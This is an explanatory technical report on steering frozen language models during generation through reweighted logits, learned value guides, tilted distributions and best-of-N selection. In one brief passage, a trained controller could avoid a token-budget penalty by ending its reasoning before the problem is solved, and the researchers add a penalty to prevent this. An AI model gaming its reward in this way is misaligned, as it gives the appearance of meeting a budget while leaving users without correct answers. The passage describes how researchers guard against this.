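# Steering a language model while it generates: guiding intermediate steps toward chosen goals

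## How a model writes step by step, and where guidance can enter

A language model is a neural network that produces text a small piece at a time, with each piece depending on all the pieces before it. Guidance during generation is a family of techniques that intervene between those pieces so that the finished text meets a chosen goal, such as avoiding abuse, fitting a file format, or reaching an answer within a fixed amount of reasoning. These techniques don't change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, so the model is called frozen. The source of the steering signal is called the guide. It can be a second neural network that scores text, a grammar, a written instruction, or a list of numbers to add inside the model.

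### From the prefix to the next token

The pieces are tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Take a user who types "The potato is a" and a model that goes on to write "good source of starch". The prompt plus everything the model has written so far is the prefix, so at the outset the prefix is just the user's four words. The network passes it through many layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, the hidden state. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, write the last stage compactly. If $h$ is the final hidden state at the current position, the output layer multiplies it by a fixed matrix $W$ and adds a fixed vector $b$. The result is a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

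$$z = Wh + b, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. The example below uses a three-token vocabulary and invented logits, with percentages rounded.

| Next token | Logit | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | After adding 3 to the logit of "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 2 | 67% | 87% | 24% |
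| cheap | 1 | 24% | 12% | 9% |
| bad | 0 | 9% | 2% | 67% |

Temperature is a constant that divides every logit before the softmax; values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. The last column shows a small example of guidance, in which a token that the model would have picked about one time in eleven becomes the most likely of the three.

A decoding method then picks the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Its main weakness, as *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out, is that it can miss a very probable word that follows a less probable one. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after removing the less probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

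*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) collects reasons for drawing text at random instead of searching for the single most probable text. In machine translation, an exact search for the most probable output often returned an empty string. The paper also compares the problem to flipping a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The single most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which is unlike almost every sequence a real coin would produce.

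Suppose the draw gives "good". That token joins the prefix, the network runs again on "The potato is a good", and "source" may now be near the top. Had the draw given "bad", the top candidate might have been "idea". The probability of a whole text $y$ given a prompt $x$ is a product with one factor per token,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. A different token at one position alters every factor after it, and plain sampling never goes back to correct anything. Much of the appeal of guidance lies here, because a small early push can redirect a long text. A mistaken push travels just as far.

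Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The model samples this text as it would any other, drawing the reasoning from the prompt and then the answer from the prompt and the reasoning together. The chain of thought is long. Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning*, ran the open model Qwen3-8B without guidance and counted an average of about 5,500 tokens per problem on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and about 14,900 on the 2024 AIME competition problems, including both reasoning and answer.

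### What counts as a step

A step is the unit at which guidance acts, and the system's designer chooses its size. The smallest step is one token. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, describe generation at this scale as a chain of reinforcement learning decisions, in which the state is the prefix, the action is the next token, and the new state is the prefix with that token added. Token-level guidance can still skip most tokens, and Hu and colleagues intervene only where the model's probabilities are spread over many candidates. With Qwen3 base models, guiding as few as 20% of tokens was sometimes enough to match or beat the heavily post-trained versions, although the outputs were scored by a reward model rather than by human readers.

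Larger steps are easier to assess because a sentence makes a claim and a line of a proof either follows or does not, whereas a single token such as "a" can't be judged right or wrong. Xia and colleagues split the chain of thought at paragraph breaks and treat each paragraph, typically a calculation or a check, as one step. This also reduces the number of calls to the guide, but the model may write a whole paragraph before the guide can respond to a mistake in it.

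Diffusion language models do not have to write from left to right. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) works with the common masked kind, which starts from a string of blanks. In each step, called a denoising pass, the network predicts a probability distribution for every blank, and the system fills in a few of them, usually those where the prediction is most certain. It repeats this until no blanks remain. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) introduces a recent open-weight diffusion model that refines blocks of 256 tokens in parallel and averages around 20 tokens per pass.

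Guidance carries over to these models fairly directly, as an extra term on the logits of each blank at each pass. Filling in several blanks at once creates a new problem, because the model predicts each blank separately and the tokens may not fit each other. Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *FastGuide*, give the example of the abbreviation CPA, which should expand to "Certified Public Accountant". Parallel decoding began the expansion correctly without guidance but failed with it. When they compared the two most confident tokens at each pass, they found at least one clashing pair in 58% of prompts without guidance and 90% with it. Their remedy reuses the compute-heavy guidance term for a whole group of tokens but recomputes the model's own predictions after each one.

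### What a goal looks like in practice

People cannot fully write down what they want from a text. Welleck and colleagues assume there is a measure of how acceptable an output is to the user, but concede that in practice we typically don't know how to measure it. A reward function stands in for that measure, and a learned scoring model often stands in for the reward function, so whatever guides generation can be two steps removed from what the user wanted.

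A reward is a number saying how well a finished text meets the goal. It can be as crude as the one in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026), which is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. This number is available only once the response is complete, but a guide has to act on a prefix such as "The potato is a". Einbinder and colleagues therefore train a classifier to estimate, from the prefix, the probability that the finished text will be safe. The usual formal target for guidance by reward is the tilted distribution, the model's own distribution over texts reweighted to favour those with higher reward.

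Rules are stricter, since output that only comes close to meeting them fails. A rule may require the output to parse as JSON, a format programs use to exchange data, or to contain certain words. A written aim such as "check the last calculation" is among the loosest forms of guidance, since the model may follow it well, badly or not at all.

A goal can also be to limit how many tokens the model uses. Xia and colleagues set a token budget for the reasoning and train a controller, a second model that decides at each step what guidance the frozen model receives. After every paragraph, they tell the controller what fraction of the budget remains. They argue that if the training reward favoured correct answers and penalised only exceeding the budget, the controller could avoid the penalty by ending the reasoning before the question is solved. Their reward therefore also penalises stopping early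 with a wrong answer.

### Before use, at the start, or along the way

Guidance during generation is one of three occasions on which people can influence what a model writes.

| | Fine-tuning | Prompting | Guidance during generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Before anyone uses the model | Before the first new token | Between steps |
| What it changes | The weights | The opening of the prefix | Probabilities, candidate steps, later parts of the prefix, or hidden states |
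| Access it needs | The weights | A text interface | Often logits or hidden states, sometimes only text |
| What a new goal requires | Another training run | New wording | A new guide, which may itself need training |

Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples or rewards, is still the leading way to make models behave as people intend. Einbinder and colleagues acknowledge this but note that it is expensive, that it can erode general abilities, and that developers must repeat it whenever the goal or the underlying model changes. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) also objects that fine-tuning produces a static model. In *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) observe that outsiders usually cannot access the weights of a closed commercial model. They also grant that expense is a weaker objection now that newer methods train only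 a small add-on.

Prompting needs no training. Pan and colleagues cite a method called URIAL, which used three worked examples and one system prompt to bring untuned models to a level comparable with fine-tuned ones. Wang and colleagues are more cautious about prompts, because minor changes in wording can produce large differences in performance. A prompt is also fixed before generation begins, so it can't be adjusted in response if the reasoning goes wrong at, say, token 3,000.

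Guidance can react as the model writes, but many methods need access to logits or hidden states. Welleck and colleagues report that commercial interfaces increasingly withhold next-token probabilities, partly for security. Guidance can also make a response worse without making it safer. Einbinder and colleagues point out that any change to a response that would have been safe anyway puts its helpfulness, coherence and style at risk, and a safety score does not measure these qualities.

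Guidance during generation can add to fine-tuning rather than replace it. Xia and colleagues steer models that had already been trained further to reason, and Tejaswi and colleagues steer models that had already learned to follow instructions. Wang and colleagues argue that the field is shifting from fine-tuning to prompting and then to control during generation, but "shift" seems too strong a word given these cases.

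### The entry points

A guide can change the probabilities by raising or lowering the logits of candidate tokens, or by ruling some tokens out. It can have the model propose several candidate steps and keep the better ones. It can insert text partway through, such as "Wait, let me verify" (an example from Xia and colleagues), and the model continues as if it had written that text itself. It can also alter the hidden state, usually by adding a fixed vector, which changes the logits.

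*PromptCD* (2026) sorts methods in much the same way, into those that act on inputs, on internal representations and on decoding. Wang and colleagues use a broader grouping, listing ROME, a technique for altering single facts in a model, alongside methods that shift hidden states. ROME changes some of the weights, so the model is no longer frozen, and this report groups it with fine-tuning.

One setting in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) is harder to classify because it edits hidden states only while the model processes the prompt. The model stores what it computes from the prompt and uses it to generate every later token, so the edits continue to affect the text. This setting intervenes at the same stage as prompting but uses the mechanism of guidance.

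### Judging only at the end

The simplest way to use a reward is best-of-N, which involves no guidance during generation. The model writes N complete answers, and the system scores each one and returns the highest scorer. This works through any text interface, and the compute required grows only in proportion to N. Welleck and colleagues cite an experiment in which choosing the best of 1,024 answers was competitive with a model trained on human preferences.

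They also give a formula for how far such selection moves the output distribution from the model's own. In terms of KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the move is at most

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,024. Sixty-four times the computation buys a little over three times the movement.

Selection is limited because it can only return answers the model wrote. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes this dependence as a fundamental limitation of sampling-based methods. If one answer in a hundred is good, sixteen independent samples contain a good one about 15% of the time, and a hundred samples about 63%. Scoring also happens only after an answer is finished, so an answer that goes wrong in its second sentence takes as much computation as a sound one.

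The boundary with stepwise guidance is somewhat blurred. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* applies best-of-N block by block, so it chooses among candidate steps. Entesari and colleagues' method samples complete answers, scores them, uses the scores to revise a set of vectors that it adds to the hidden state at each position, and then samples again. It therefore evaluates complete drafts but intervenes while the model is generating the next one. With the same number of drafts as best-of-N, it had the highest average reward of the methods they compared in six of seven combinations of model and task. The method was built to raise that reward, so the more reassuring finding may be that diversity and coherence stayed close to those of best-of-N.

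### From GPT-2 to reasoning models

In 2017 and 2018 researchers were already biasing generation towards lists of keywords or the scores of classifiers, but this often made the text less fluent. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) kept the weights of a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 frozen and attached very small models of the attribute they wanted, either a list of topic words or a single-layer classifier. At every token, they shifted GPT-2's internal activations along the gradient of the attribute score, which is the direction that raises the score fastest. The user could adjust the strength of the shift, and a strength of zero gave back the original model. Given the opening "The potato", the model wrote "The potato is a pretty bad idea" when steered towards negative sentiment, and a passage about health research when steered towards science.

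Methods from 2021 intervene closer to the network's output than earlier ones. *Plug and Play with Prompts* (2024) describes two examples. FUDGE, by Yang and Klein, uses a classifier to adjust the next-token probabilities, and the other method uses language models trained on labelled classes of text as discriminators.

Goals in those years were mostly topic, sentiment and toxicity, which a reader can often recognise from a few words. Chain-of-thought prompting, introduced in 2022, added tasks where a text can read well throughout and still be wrong. That same year, Uesato and colleagues showed that a verifier trained to judge each step of a solution can outperform one trained to judge only the whole. Systems that search over reasoning steps followed in 2023. More recent guides steer the reasoning itself. Some stop it at a set budget, and others add vectors that make the model backtrack more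 or less. Xia and colleagues built a controller that chooses one of seven moves before each paragraph, including planning, exploring an alternative, checking and concluding.

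## What it means to reach a goal, and the value of an unfinished text

A reward alone poorly describes what people want from a guided model. If the reward counts polite phrases, a reply that repeats "thank you" forty times may outscore every useful reply. The standard objective therefore adds a penalty for straying from what the original model would have written. Together, the reward and penalty give an exact formula for how often the system should produce each text, and another for how likely each next token should be, though the second formula depends on a number that is usually impossible to compute.

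### Trading reward against distance

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the frozen model's probability of writing the finished text $y$ after the prompt $x$, and let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for that text. A guided system produces texts with some other distribution, $q$. The objective scores $q$ as follows:

$$J_\beta(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The first term is the average reward of texts from $q$. The KL divergence in the second term is the average of $\log(q/p)$ over the same distribution. It is zero when $q$ and $p$ are equal and grows as $q$ gives more probability to texts that are unlikely under the model. The positive constant $\beta$ determines how much average reward must increase to justify a given increase in KL divergence. At $\beta = 0.5$, an extra unit of KL divergence is worthwhile only if average reward rises by at least half a unit.

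*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) traces this objective to work on optimal control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, which Ziegler and colleagues adapted to language models in 2019. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of fine-tuning, optimizes the same objective by changing the model's weights.

The best $q$ turns out to be the tilted distribution, which multiplies the model's probability for each text by an exponential of its reward:

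$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Dymetman's proof takes two lines. Writing out the KL divergence from any candidate $q$ to the tilted distribution gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^*) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[r(x,y)] + \log Z$$

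and rearranging gives

$$J_\beta(q) = \beta \log Z - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^*)$$

Only the last term depends on $q$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the tilted distribution is the single best choice. By the same equation, any other distribution falls short of the optimum by an amount proportional to its KL divergence from the tilted one. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) also shows this.

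If two texts earn the same reward, the tilt doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities, so what the model learned about fluency and relevance still determines which is more likely. If one text earns one unit more reward than the other, its relative probability rises by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as an update of beliefs, where the original model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that this equivalence was already familiar from research that treats control as inference.

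The Bayesian reading is useful in practice because it separates choosing a target distribution from sampling from it. A guided system can fail because the reward doesn't capture what people care about, or because the algorithm samples the target poorly, and these two faults need different repairs. Korbak and colleagues treat fine-tuning and guidance during generation as two ways of approximating the same posterior. They concede that their account offers little help with settings such as $\beta$.

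### Hard rules and the choice of β

The tilted distribution can use any non-negative weight $w(y)$ in place of the exponential, provided the model can produce at least one text with positive weight. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. A reply containing a curse word gets weight 0 and every other reply gets weight 1. The result is the model's own distribution conditioned on obeying the rule, so the allowed replies keep their relative probabilities. Dymetman proves that, of all the distributions that always obey the rule, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original model.

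Using a *reward* of 1 or 0 is less strict than using a *weight* of 1 or 0. A bad text with a reward of 0 still has weight $e^0 = 1$, so it remains possible but becomes less likely relative to the good ones. The odds of a good text are the model's original odds multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$, so the distribution approaches the hard rule as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero. Dymetman recommends choosing the success rate one wants and calculating $\beta$ from it, since a figure such as 95% is easier to understand than a setting of 0.25.

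Best-of-N selection is closely related to tilting. With rewards of 1 and 0 and ties broken at random, its output follows a tilted distribution exactly for some $\beta$, because selection changes how often good texts appear without changing their probabilities relative to one another. With graded rewards, the match is looser. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes best-of-N as an approximation that holds under simplifying assumptions and can fail for finite N.

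### From finished texts to the next token

The tilted distribution describes finished texts, but a model writing from left to right has to pick a token now. The link between the two is the value of a prefix, defined as the average weight of the finished texts that the frozen model would go on to write from it. With the prompt left out of the notation,

$$V(y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\,[\,w(y) \mid y_{\le t}\,]$$

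where $y_{\le t}$ is the text up to and including token $t$. For a hard rule, this is the probability that the model will satisfy the rule if nobody intervenes again. The value of a finished text is its weight, and the value before the first token is $Z$.

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, prove that the value is all a guide needs to know. To find how often a text from the tilted distribution begins with a given prefix, add up the probabilities of all the finished texts that begin that way:

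$$p^*(y_{\le t}) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(y_{\le t})\, V(y_{\le t})$$

Dividing by the same expression for the prefix one token shorter cancels $Z$ and leaves the rule for the next token:

$$p^*(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\, \frac{V(y_{\le t})}{V(y_{<t})}$$

The formula multiplies the model's probability for each candidate token by the value of the prefix that the token would create, then divides by the value of the current prefix. The results sum to one because the current value is the average of the values one token ahead. The method is exact because, over a whole text, the value in each numerator cancels with the denominator of the next step, leaving $p(y)\,w(y)/Z$, the tilted distribution.

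Rohatgi and colleagues point out that Yang and Klein had used this identity in FUDGE. The same quantity has several names. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) call it an optimal "twist" in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, and *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) derives the same next-token rule with a "soft value".

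For example, a model might generate A as its first token with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. A good ending follows A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. Without steering, the model reaches a good ending 26% of the time, 8% through A and 18% through B.

Suppose first that the text must have a good ending. The value of A is 0.1 and the value of B is 0.9. Multiplying these by the model's probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, gives 0.08 and 0.18, and dividing by their sum gives A a probability of 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. Because B's value is nine times A's, the odds change from four to one in favour of A to nine to four in favour of B.

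Now suppose that a good ending earns a reward of 1 and a bad one earns 0, with $\beta = 1$. The value of A is $0.1e + 0.9 \approx 1.17$, and the value of B is $0.9e + 0.1 \approx 2.55$. The products are about 0.94 and 0.51, so A has a probability of 0.65. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 reduces A's probability to 0.49.

| Target | First token is A | Good ending | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
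| Original model | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Reward 1 or 0, β = 1 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Reward 1 or 0, β = 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Reward 1 or 0, β = 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Good ending compulsory | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.35 |

Even the hard rule does not eliminate A. Some good texts begin with A, and the model writes them nearly half as often as good texts that begin with B, so the target keeps them in that proportion. A system that always picked B would also reach a good ending every time, as long as it kept guiding the ending, but it would never write the good texts that begin with A.

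The value is the average of the *exponentiated* reward, so it depends on how much the reward varies as well as on its average. A prefix that always leads to a reward of 0.5 has the same average reward as one that leads to 1 or 0 with equal chance. At $\beta = 1$, the second prefix's value is only about 13% higher, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 74 times as high. A guide that predicts the average reward and then exponentiates it will therefore undervalue prefixes whose reward varies, and the error grows as $\beta$ falls.

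### Why exact values are usually out of reach

The two-token example has only four finished texts, so their weights are easy to add up. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible ten-token continuations. Zhao and colleagues explain that the optimal guide is unavailable because it requires a sum over all possible continuations, and *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) gives the same reason.

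Sampling continuations is the obvious alternative to computing the sum, and it sometimes works. A hundred continuations each from A and B above would yield about 10 and 90 good endings respectively, enough to tell them apart. But if only one continuation in 10,000 succeeds even from the best prefix, a hundred samples will contain no successes 99% of the time. Every candidate then appears worthless. The system would also have to repeat the sampling for every candidate token at every step.

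For hard rules, computing the value resembles a counting problem. If the model gives every string the same probability, the value of a prefix is the fraction of its continuations that satisfy the rule. Rohatgi and colleagues draw on a 1989 result by Sinclair and Jerrum, which shows how a method for approximately counting the solutions to a constraint problem can also produce random solutions. Counting solutions can be very difficult, so practical systems usually train a network to predict the value or use a cruder score.

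### How much work a true value would save

Rohatgi and colleagues measure the possible saving by comparing two ways of sampling the tilted distribution. Outcome-level rejection sampling has the model write a complete text, accepts it with a probability proportional to its weight, and starts again if the text fails. The amount of work depends on the sequence-level coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any complete text:

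$$C_{\text{seq}} = \max_y \frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}$$

Action-level rejection sampling uses the value to accept or reject one step at a time. Its work grows with the number of steps multiplied by the action-level coverage coefficient, which is the largest such factor for any single step:

$$C_{\text{act}} = \max_{t,\, y_{\le t}} \frac{p^*(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

In one of their test cases, the model writes a string of letters, each equally likely to be a, b or c, and the rule forbids c. Under the target, a and b each have probability 1/2 instead of 1/3, so each permitted letter is 1.5 times as likely as under the model. Over 100 letters, those factors multiply to about $4 \times 10^{17}$, which is the average number of complete drafts the first method needs. The second method needs about 1.5 attempts per letter, or 150 in all.

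The example makes stepwise guidance look a little easier than it usually is. A single c shows immediately that the text has failed, so the value is trivial to compute, whereas in most tasks someone first has to obtain it. Rohatgi and colleagues state that the action-level coefficient never exceeds the sequence-level one, but the A/B example contradicts this. When a good ending is required, the sequence-level coefficient is 1/0.26, or about 3.8. After A, however, the target raises the probability of a good ending from 0.1 to 1, a factor of 10. Stepwise rejection therefore does not necessarily take less computation for short texts, although the exponential saving for long ones is real.

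Rohatgi and colleagues prove that without a value function, any method with access only to the model's samples and the rewards of complete texts must, in the worst case, evaluate a number of texts proportional to the sequence-level coefficient. Zhu and Lu likewise prove that without intermediate guidance, the work can grow exponentially with the number of reasoning steps. They also show that an approximate value function can reduce this to polynomial growth, provided that its error at each step shrinks as the text gets longer.

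### Should the system sample or maximise?

The theory so far assumes the aim is to sample from the tilted distribution. Someone who wants a correct proof might reasonably ask why the system shouldn't just search for the text with the highest reward.

Setting $\beta$ to zero removes the KL penalty and leaves only the reward to maximise. If a single text scores highest, the best distribution puts all its probability on that text. Korbak and colleagues argue that this would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They point to systems for translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks that became less fluent and less varied when researchers trained them to maximise a reward.

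Dymetman observes that when correct answers earn a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0, every distribution over correct answers gets the same perfect score, so the objective does not favour preserving the original model's full variety over repeating one correct answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) warns that a model concentrated on one answer can remain confident when the inputs shift and the answer is no longer right. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the tendency to collapse to the maximising objective itself and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning.

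For some tasks the lost variety hardly matters. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a person asking for a translation or a summary may care only about the best one. They reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor. Methods that use many samples can do better, such as taking the most common answer from several chains of thought. These are good reasons to examine the distribution before choosing an answer, but weaker reasons to give the user a random sample from it.

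There is also some practical evidence that the KL penalty is not always needed. Dymetman notes that some recent work on training models to reason has dropped it as needlessly conservative for long chains of thought. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that, in fine-tuning, explicit penalties often made little difference compared with stopping early at a chosen KL divergence. For the same divergence, they gave a higher measured reward than early stopping, but no higher true reward. These findings concern training and may not apply to guiding a frozen model.

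More surprisingly, sampling can be better than maximising at finding high-reward texts. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which the model writes random strings of 0s and 1s, here 20 digits long. A string starting with 1 always earns a reward of 1/512. A string starting with 0 earns a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening, and otherwise earns nothing. Each text's weight is its reward, so the value of a first digit of 1 is 1/512 and that of a 0 is 1/1,024.

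Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most promising partial texts at each step. Guided by these correct values, unless it can keep more than 512 partial texts, it discards every string starting with 0 and finishes with a reward of 1/512. Sampling by value chooses 0 a third of the time, and the values then guide it to the full reward, so its average reward is above 1/3.

The failure comes from combining a maximising search with an averaged value. If the guide instead gave the best reward reachable from each prefix, even a search that kept only one draft would find the top-scoring text. Rohatgi and colleagues explain that averages are the natural thing to learn because sampled continuations give direct estimates of them, but not of the best reachable reward. They add that beam search does better than sampling in other cases, so their example does not settle which method is better.

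Sampling does not guarantee variety either, because even a perfect sampler would reproduce the imbalances in its target distribution. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) shows that this distribution tends to be concentrated under common settings. If two answers are equally correct but the model writes one of them a hundred times as often, the tilted distribution keeps the ratio at a hundred to one. If their rewards differ by only 0.1, a $\beta$ of 0.01 multiplies the ratio by about 22,000 in favour of the better-scoring answer.

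The right target also depends on what happens to the text afterwards. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) consider systems that will generate several answers and keep the best. They measure success by win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the new system's output to the original model's. They prove that the ideal distribution is still tilted, but by a transformed reward that accounts for the later selection. On dialogue and summarisation data, training with such rewards improved the win rate after selection by up to 3–8% over other training methods. Tilting by the raw reward is therefore a sensible default, but not always the right target.

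How strongly to steer toward the reward probably depends on how far people trust it. If a proof checker supplies the reward, using a very small $\beta$ or a search risks little except a loss of variety. If the reward comes from a learned model of what readers like, the highest scores may reflect that model's mistakes, and staying close to the original distribution offers some protection. A system can also combine sampling with search by drawing several texts and keeping the one with the highest reward. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, when rewards are 0 or 1, the best of enough samples has nearly as high an average reward as the tilted distribution, as long as the sampler gives most of that distribution's texts a reasonable fraction of their proper probability.

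## Reweighting the next token with a learned guide

The exact value of a prefix is usually impractical to compute, so practical systems use a learned score instead. Much of the research on this technique has tried to find a score that is accurate on unfinished text and fast enough to compute thousands of times per answer. More recently, researchers have questioned whether every token needs a score.

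### One decoding step

Suppose the goal is formal English and the text so far is "Do you". The frozen model runs once and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Scoring all of them with the guide would take too long, so the system keeps only the k most probable, where k is 10 in some systems and 200 in others. It adds each candidate to the text so far, and the guide scores the k extended texts. The system then multiplies each candidate's probability by a weight based on its score, rescales the results to sum to one, and samples a token. It appends that token to the text and repeats the process.

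The table adapts an example from Yang and Klein's *FUDGE* (2021), with invented numbers and only three candidates. The guide here is a classifier that estimates how likely the finished sentence is to be formal.

| Candidate | Model's probability | Chance of a formal sentence | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| want | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.120 | 37% |
| prefer | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.200 | 62% |
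| wanna | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 1% |

Most methods of this kind fit one formula,

$$q(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \propto p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\, e^{\lambda\, s(y_{\le t})}$$

where $s$ is the guide's score for the extended prefix and $\lambda$ is the strength of the guidance. If $s$ is the logarithm of the true value and $\lambda$ is 1, the formula is the exact next-token rule for the tilted distribution, apart from the candidates that the system dropped.

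Dropping candidates keeps out tokens to which the model assigns low probability, but it also prevents the guide from promoting a good token ranked below the cut-off. Yang and Klein give this as one reason their method cannot guarantee the desired attribute.

A guide that returns one number per prefix has to process k prefixes for every token the system writes. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Merge and Guide*, estimate that this increases computation nearly k-fold. Hu and colleagues likewise estimate about a 10-fold increase when k is 10 and the guide is as large as the language model. That figure seems to count only the guide's computation, so including the model's own pass would bring it to about 11. A smaller guide would require less computation.

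### Where the score comes from

FUDGE uses a small classifier that predicts, from the beginning of a text, whether the finished text will have an attribute such as formality. To train it, Yang and Klein took finished texts labeled for the attribute, cut each one off after every token, and gave every fragment the label of the whole text. The classifier therefore learns to predict the attribute even from fragments that show no sign of it yet.

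To test FUDGE, researchers had GPT-2 Medium complete rhyming couplets. The second line had to be in iambic pentameter, rhyme with the first, and end a sentence. Without guidance, the model never met all three requirements, and a version fine-tuned for the task succeeded 21% of the time. With one classifier for each requirement, FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time. (Shakespeare's own lines passed the automatic checker only 45% of the time.) In one couplet, the line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, the system could have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth.

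In *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), the score comes from two more language models. The researchers fine-tuned an "expert" on comments that no annotator had marked as toxic and an "anti-expert" on toxic ones. At each token they added the difference between the two models' logits to those of the frozen model:

$$\tilde z = z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})$$

Both extra models produce grammatical text in the style of internet comments, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of what they share and leaves mainly the difference in toxicity. GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts on 52% of prompts. Sampling from the non-toxic expert alone reduced this only to 46%, but using the difference between the two experts reduced it to 13%. However, the text became harder for a larger model to predict, a rough sign of lost fluency.

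The difference of logits is closely related to the value of a prefix. Under the exact rule, the target's probability for a token divided by the model's own equals the value after the token divided by the value before it. If fine-tuning made a small model match its own tilted distribution exactly, the log-ratio between the tuned and untuned versions would be the logarithm of that value ratio. Adding the difference to a larger model's logits would then steer the larger model with the small model's values. This assumes that a prefix that is promising for one model is promising for the other.

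*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a single model before and after it was trained on human preferences. At each step, the method chooses the token whose probability the training raised by the largest factor. It considers only tokens that are fairly likely under the trained model, because otherwise a token that had risen from one in a million to one in ten thousand could be chosen. Across four models and six datasets, a reward model scored the results higher than the trained model's ordinary greedy output in 60% to 99% of comparisons. The method requires running both versions of the model.

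ARGS (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) applies an ordinary reward model to the unfinished text instead of training a new guide. As Einbinder and colleagues describe it, ARGS adds a multiple of the reward to each top candidate's probability and picks the candidate with the highest total. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) identifies the weakness of this approach, which is that such reward models are trained only on complete responses. "You should never" could begin good advice or terrible advice, and the reward model wasn't trained to average over the two.

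According to Xu and colleagues, Transfer Q* (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) generates a full response after every candidate token so that the reward model can score a complete text. For a 256-token answer with ten candidates at each step, one completion per candidate requires about 326,000 extra tokens. The score of a single completion is also a noisy estimate of the average over all possible completions.

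Controlled Decoding (Mudgal et al., 2023) moves this computation into training. It trains a value model on finished texts and their rewards to predict the final reward from a prefix. During generation, the value model scores each candidate directly. The method then exponentiates the predicted reward, which undervalues prefixes whose final rewards vary widely.

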